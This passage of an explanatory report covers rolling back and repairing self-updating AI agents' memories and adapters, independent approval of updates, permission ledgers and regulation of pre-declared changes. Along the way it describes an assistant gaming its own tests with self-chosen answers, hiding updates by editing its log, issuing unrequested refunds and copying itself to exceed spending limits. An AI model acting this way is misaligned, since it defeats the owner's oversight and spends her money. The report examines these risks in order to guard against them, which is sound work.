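For the shop, this set contains the record, the lesson, the skill and the workflow step. It doesn't include a note about which greeting customers prefer, so the owner has no reason to withdraw that note.

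Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, turn this into a repair procedure:

1. The system withdraws the whole affected set before it repairs anything, so that the agent can't use a bad item in the meantime.
2. It rebuilds items from the sources that remain, starting with those that other items depend on.
3. It tests each replacement.
4. It puts a replacement into use only if it passes and everything it depends on has also been repaired.

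When Zhao and colleagues deleted or corrected a source or changed a tool, six existing memory systems without such a procedure left 69.8–94.3% of affected items in use. With a complete dependency record, the procedure left none. In step 3, checking only format wrongly passed 88.6% of faulty replacements, and checking only task performance wrongly passed 29.8%.

After deletions, the procedure restored only 22.4% of the learned items it might have repaired in one set of tasks and 5.1% in another. Attempting every possible repair would have raised these figures only slightly, because many items could not be rebuilt without the deleted source.

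A missing arrow hides everything beyond it. If each of the three arrows in the shop's chain has a 1% chance of being missing, the workflow step escapes withdrawal about 3% of the time. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, removing 1% of the arrows left 17.7% of affected items in use, and removing 5% left 61.8%. Those figures are close to what one would expect if each item hung on a single chain of about 19 arrows:

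$$1-0.99^{19}\approx 17\%, \qquad 1-0.95^{19}\approx 62\%.$$

An agent that keeps building on its own work therefore needs nearly perfect records.

A model that writes a lesson can't be relied on to identify which texts in its context influenced it, so it is hard to know which arrows to draw. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) uses a cautious rule that counts everything in the context as a source. The paper proves that any item the rule doesn't mark as affected is independent of the deleted message, provided that the original messages are independent of one another. This follows because the model's output depends only on its context, its weights and chance, and the deleted message was never in the context of an unmarked item, either directly or through another item.

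The rule can sweep up a lot of innocent material. If a memory draws on $f$ messages and the owner deletes a random share $p$ of all messages, the memory survives with probability

$$(1-p)^f.$$

Deleting 1% of messages should therefore remove about 4% of memories that draw on four messages each, and about 78% of those that draw on 150. Ameur and colleagues measured 3.8% when the model wrote its memories from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries. The small batches also led to better answers. A designer can make later repairs much easier by limiting what the model reads when it writes to memory.

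*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) similarly recommends that when someone deletes a message, the system regenerate any summary based on it from the remaining messages. It also recommends including summaries in the model's context only selectively, because each one adds to what may need repair.

Retesting should extend beyond the affected set. Gordon could prove that the unaffected parts of a finite-state plan needed no recheck, but a language model processes many notes together, so removing one may change how much weight it gives the rest. The owner should retest the rebuilt items and whatever uses them, and also run a sample of ordinary emails through the whole assistant.

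There is little research on such repairs. Chen and colleagues found that the papers they surveyed concentrate on what an agent stores, retrieves and does, and offer little evidence on repairing derived items or on what happens when learning resumes. Of the 12 groups of evaluations they compared, 11 directly tested whether stored material affected later behaviour, but none directly tested rollback or deletion. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) also lists the reliability of tracing dependencies as an open question.

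### Why weights resist this treatment

The owner can record which examples went into a training run, but the run blends their effects, so the record can only link each example to everything the model does. Wei and colleagues note that people can compare versions of instructions, memories and code directly, whereas explaining a difference between two sets of weights may take further experiments. Reading the training data may not explain the difference either. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, cite evidence that a model can pass a trait to another through generated data that never mentions the trait.

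Zhao and colleagues tried repairing an adapter, a small removable set of weights, together with the items stored outside it. They measured how well the adapter suppressed what it was supposed to forget and how often the agent's actions still used invalid information.

| Repair | Forgetting score of the adapter | Actions that used invalid information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 100% |
| Stored items only | 12.5% | 0% |
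| Adapter only | 85.7% | 83.4% |
| Both | 86.4% | 0% |

Neither repair can replace the other. Retraining the adapter on the remaining data scored 91.8%, somewhat higher than the method in the table, but took 8.4 times as much computing. An owner who expects to need such repairs could train a separate adapter on each batch of data, so that she can remove a whole batch. She would still have to trace any notes or training data that the agent produced while the adapter was in place.

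### Who approves an update

The assistant proposes the refund skill because its ratings went up. If it also decides whether to keep the skill, it will probably judge the skill by those same ratings, so the second decision adds no new information. An approver helps when it has different evidence, such as the owner's bank statement, or different interests.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* requires the evidence for a new version of an agent to come from outside that version's control. Several reviewing programs with different names don't provide independent approval if the new version controls them all.

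Even updates meant to improve safety need this check. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes small programs to detect dangerous actions and improves them over time. With two of the models tested, more than 20% of the new safety programs had security flaws on average. A separate auditing agent reviewed each program before the system could reuse it. For programming tasks with a DeepSeek model, this cut the share of flawed programs from 44.8% to 8.2%. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model counted the flawed programs. An auditor built on the same model that wrote the programs may also miss the same flaws.

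Separation matters most when an update changes the tests. Suppose the assistant proposes replacing the gate's old emails with recent ones, using its own best-rated replies as the correct answers, and many of those replies gave refunds that nobody had asked for. The assistant would score better without having changed, and the gate would reject updates that made the assistant more careful. Gong and colleagues warn of this loop, in which an evaluator revised on outputs it once selected gets worse at detecting the same faults.

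Wei and colleagues let an agent revise its own internal critics but never the final assessment that decides its score. Tests do sometimes need to change, for instance when the shop starts selling a new kind of product. The owner can then run the old and new tests on the same versions of the assistant, including one she knows is bad. If the bad version fails the old test but passes the new one, the new test is faulty. Pu and colleagues raise the same concern about changes to audit and rollback procedures, since an agent that can edit its own log can hide the updates that most need undoing.

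She can't approve every note herself. The gate could reasonably accept ordinary notes and send her anything that adds a permission or affects the tests, the log or the backups.

### Copies, replacements and restored versions

Rollback seems simple for one assistant with one memory file, but it is harder when the assistant can copy itself or replace itself with a new version. Suppose a shop owner lets an assistant pay out $500 a week, and it has already spent $300 when it makes two copies of itself to handle a busy day. If each copy inherits the original $500 permission, the copies could bring the week's total to $1,300 while each stays within its limit.

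*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* proposes an outside ledger that treats permission as a fixed stock:

- When an agent splits, its copies divide what is left. Here they would share $200.
- When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger activates one and blocks the other in a single step, so a crash can't leave both running.
- When the owner withdraws a permission, every version that derives its authority from it loses that authority too. A copy that was offline finds out the next time it tries a protected action.
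- When she restores an old version, the ledger registers it as a new one. The restored assistant doesn't get back the $300 it has already spent, or any permission she has since withdrawn.

The paper proves these properties assuming that every protected action passes through the ledger and that the record of descent is complete. Its prototype made all 32 expected decisions in each of two setups, but it did not verify the identity of the programs that called it, which a real system would have to do.

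### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring the memory file doesn't recover a payment, so the owner can only ask the customer to return it, which is a new action with its own risks. The guarantee in the ledger paper explicitly excludes reversing completed physical outcomes.

Information that has left the system also cannot be deleted. Ameur and colleagues list three things that no method of deleting stored memories can remove: what the model's weights already contain, what other messages repeat, and what someone copied out beforehand. Copies inside the system can also be hard to delete. They found that mem0, a widely used memory program, wrote the old text of a deleted memory into a separate history table. Their own system encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of its sources, so destroying one key makes everything derived from it unreadable, even in old backups. In a simulated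 attack with access to every file and the current keys, the researchers recovered 70 of 71 deleted secrets after ordinary deletion and none with their system.

A full rollback discards good updates along with bad ones. If the owner restores the memory file from before the disputed refund, she loses two months of notes about fraudsters and gets back outdated notes about prices. *MemTxn* (2026) restores an agent's complete memory after faults but does not establish that the restored memories are true. Selective repair keeps more of the good updates, but it relies on the dependency record.

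Rollback also leaves the original cause in place. Customers still give good ratings for refunds, so the assistant may well learn the same lesson again, as the agent in the refund simulation did starting from an empty memory. Passing tests on the day of the repair shows very little about how the assistant will behave over the following month. Chen and colleagues recommend letting the agent resume learning for a set number of updates after a repair and then repeating the same tests.

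It makes sense to delay effects that can't be undone. *MemTX* (2026) separates writing a memory from accepting it as a belief, and restricts irreversible actions until the memories behind them have matured. The shop could let a new lesson shape the wording of replies at once but keep it from influencing payments for two weeks. The owner could then correct most of the mistakes the lesson caused during that time.

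### Changes declared in advance

Regulators can't reassess a product after every update, so the United States and the European Union have both adopted a compromise in which the developer describes future changes at the start.

In the US, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without another submission. The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, first issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain:

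- a description of the specific changes the maker intends;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with criteria it must meet;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another.

For example, the maker of software that reads chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release the result only if it still detects a stated share of tumours. A plan can cover changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals. The maker proposes and tests each update itself, but it will generally need a new submission to alter the plan, for instance by lowering the share of tumours the software must detect.

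The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

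Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The assistant creates roughly this kind of feedback loop when it learns from ratings that its own refunds produced.

The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas for most of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The same company can therefore both propose future changes and accept them. Authorities can inspect the documentation later, but this separates the two roles less strongly than FDA review does.

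Under both approaches, as under Gordon's, someone decides in advance which kinds of change need no new approval. She relied on proofs, while regulators mostly rely on tests that the developer runs after each change. The developer must also be able to describe the changes beforehand. That is feasible for retraining on X-rays from a new scanner, but much harder for an agent that writes its own tools. The developer may be able to specify only the permissions a new tool can have and the tests it must pass.
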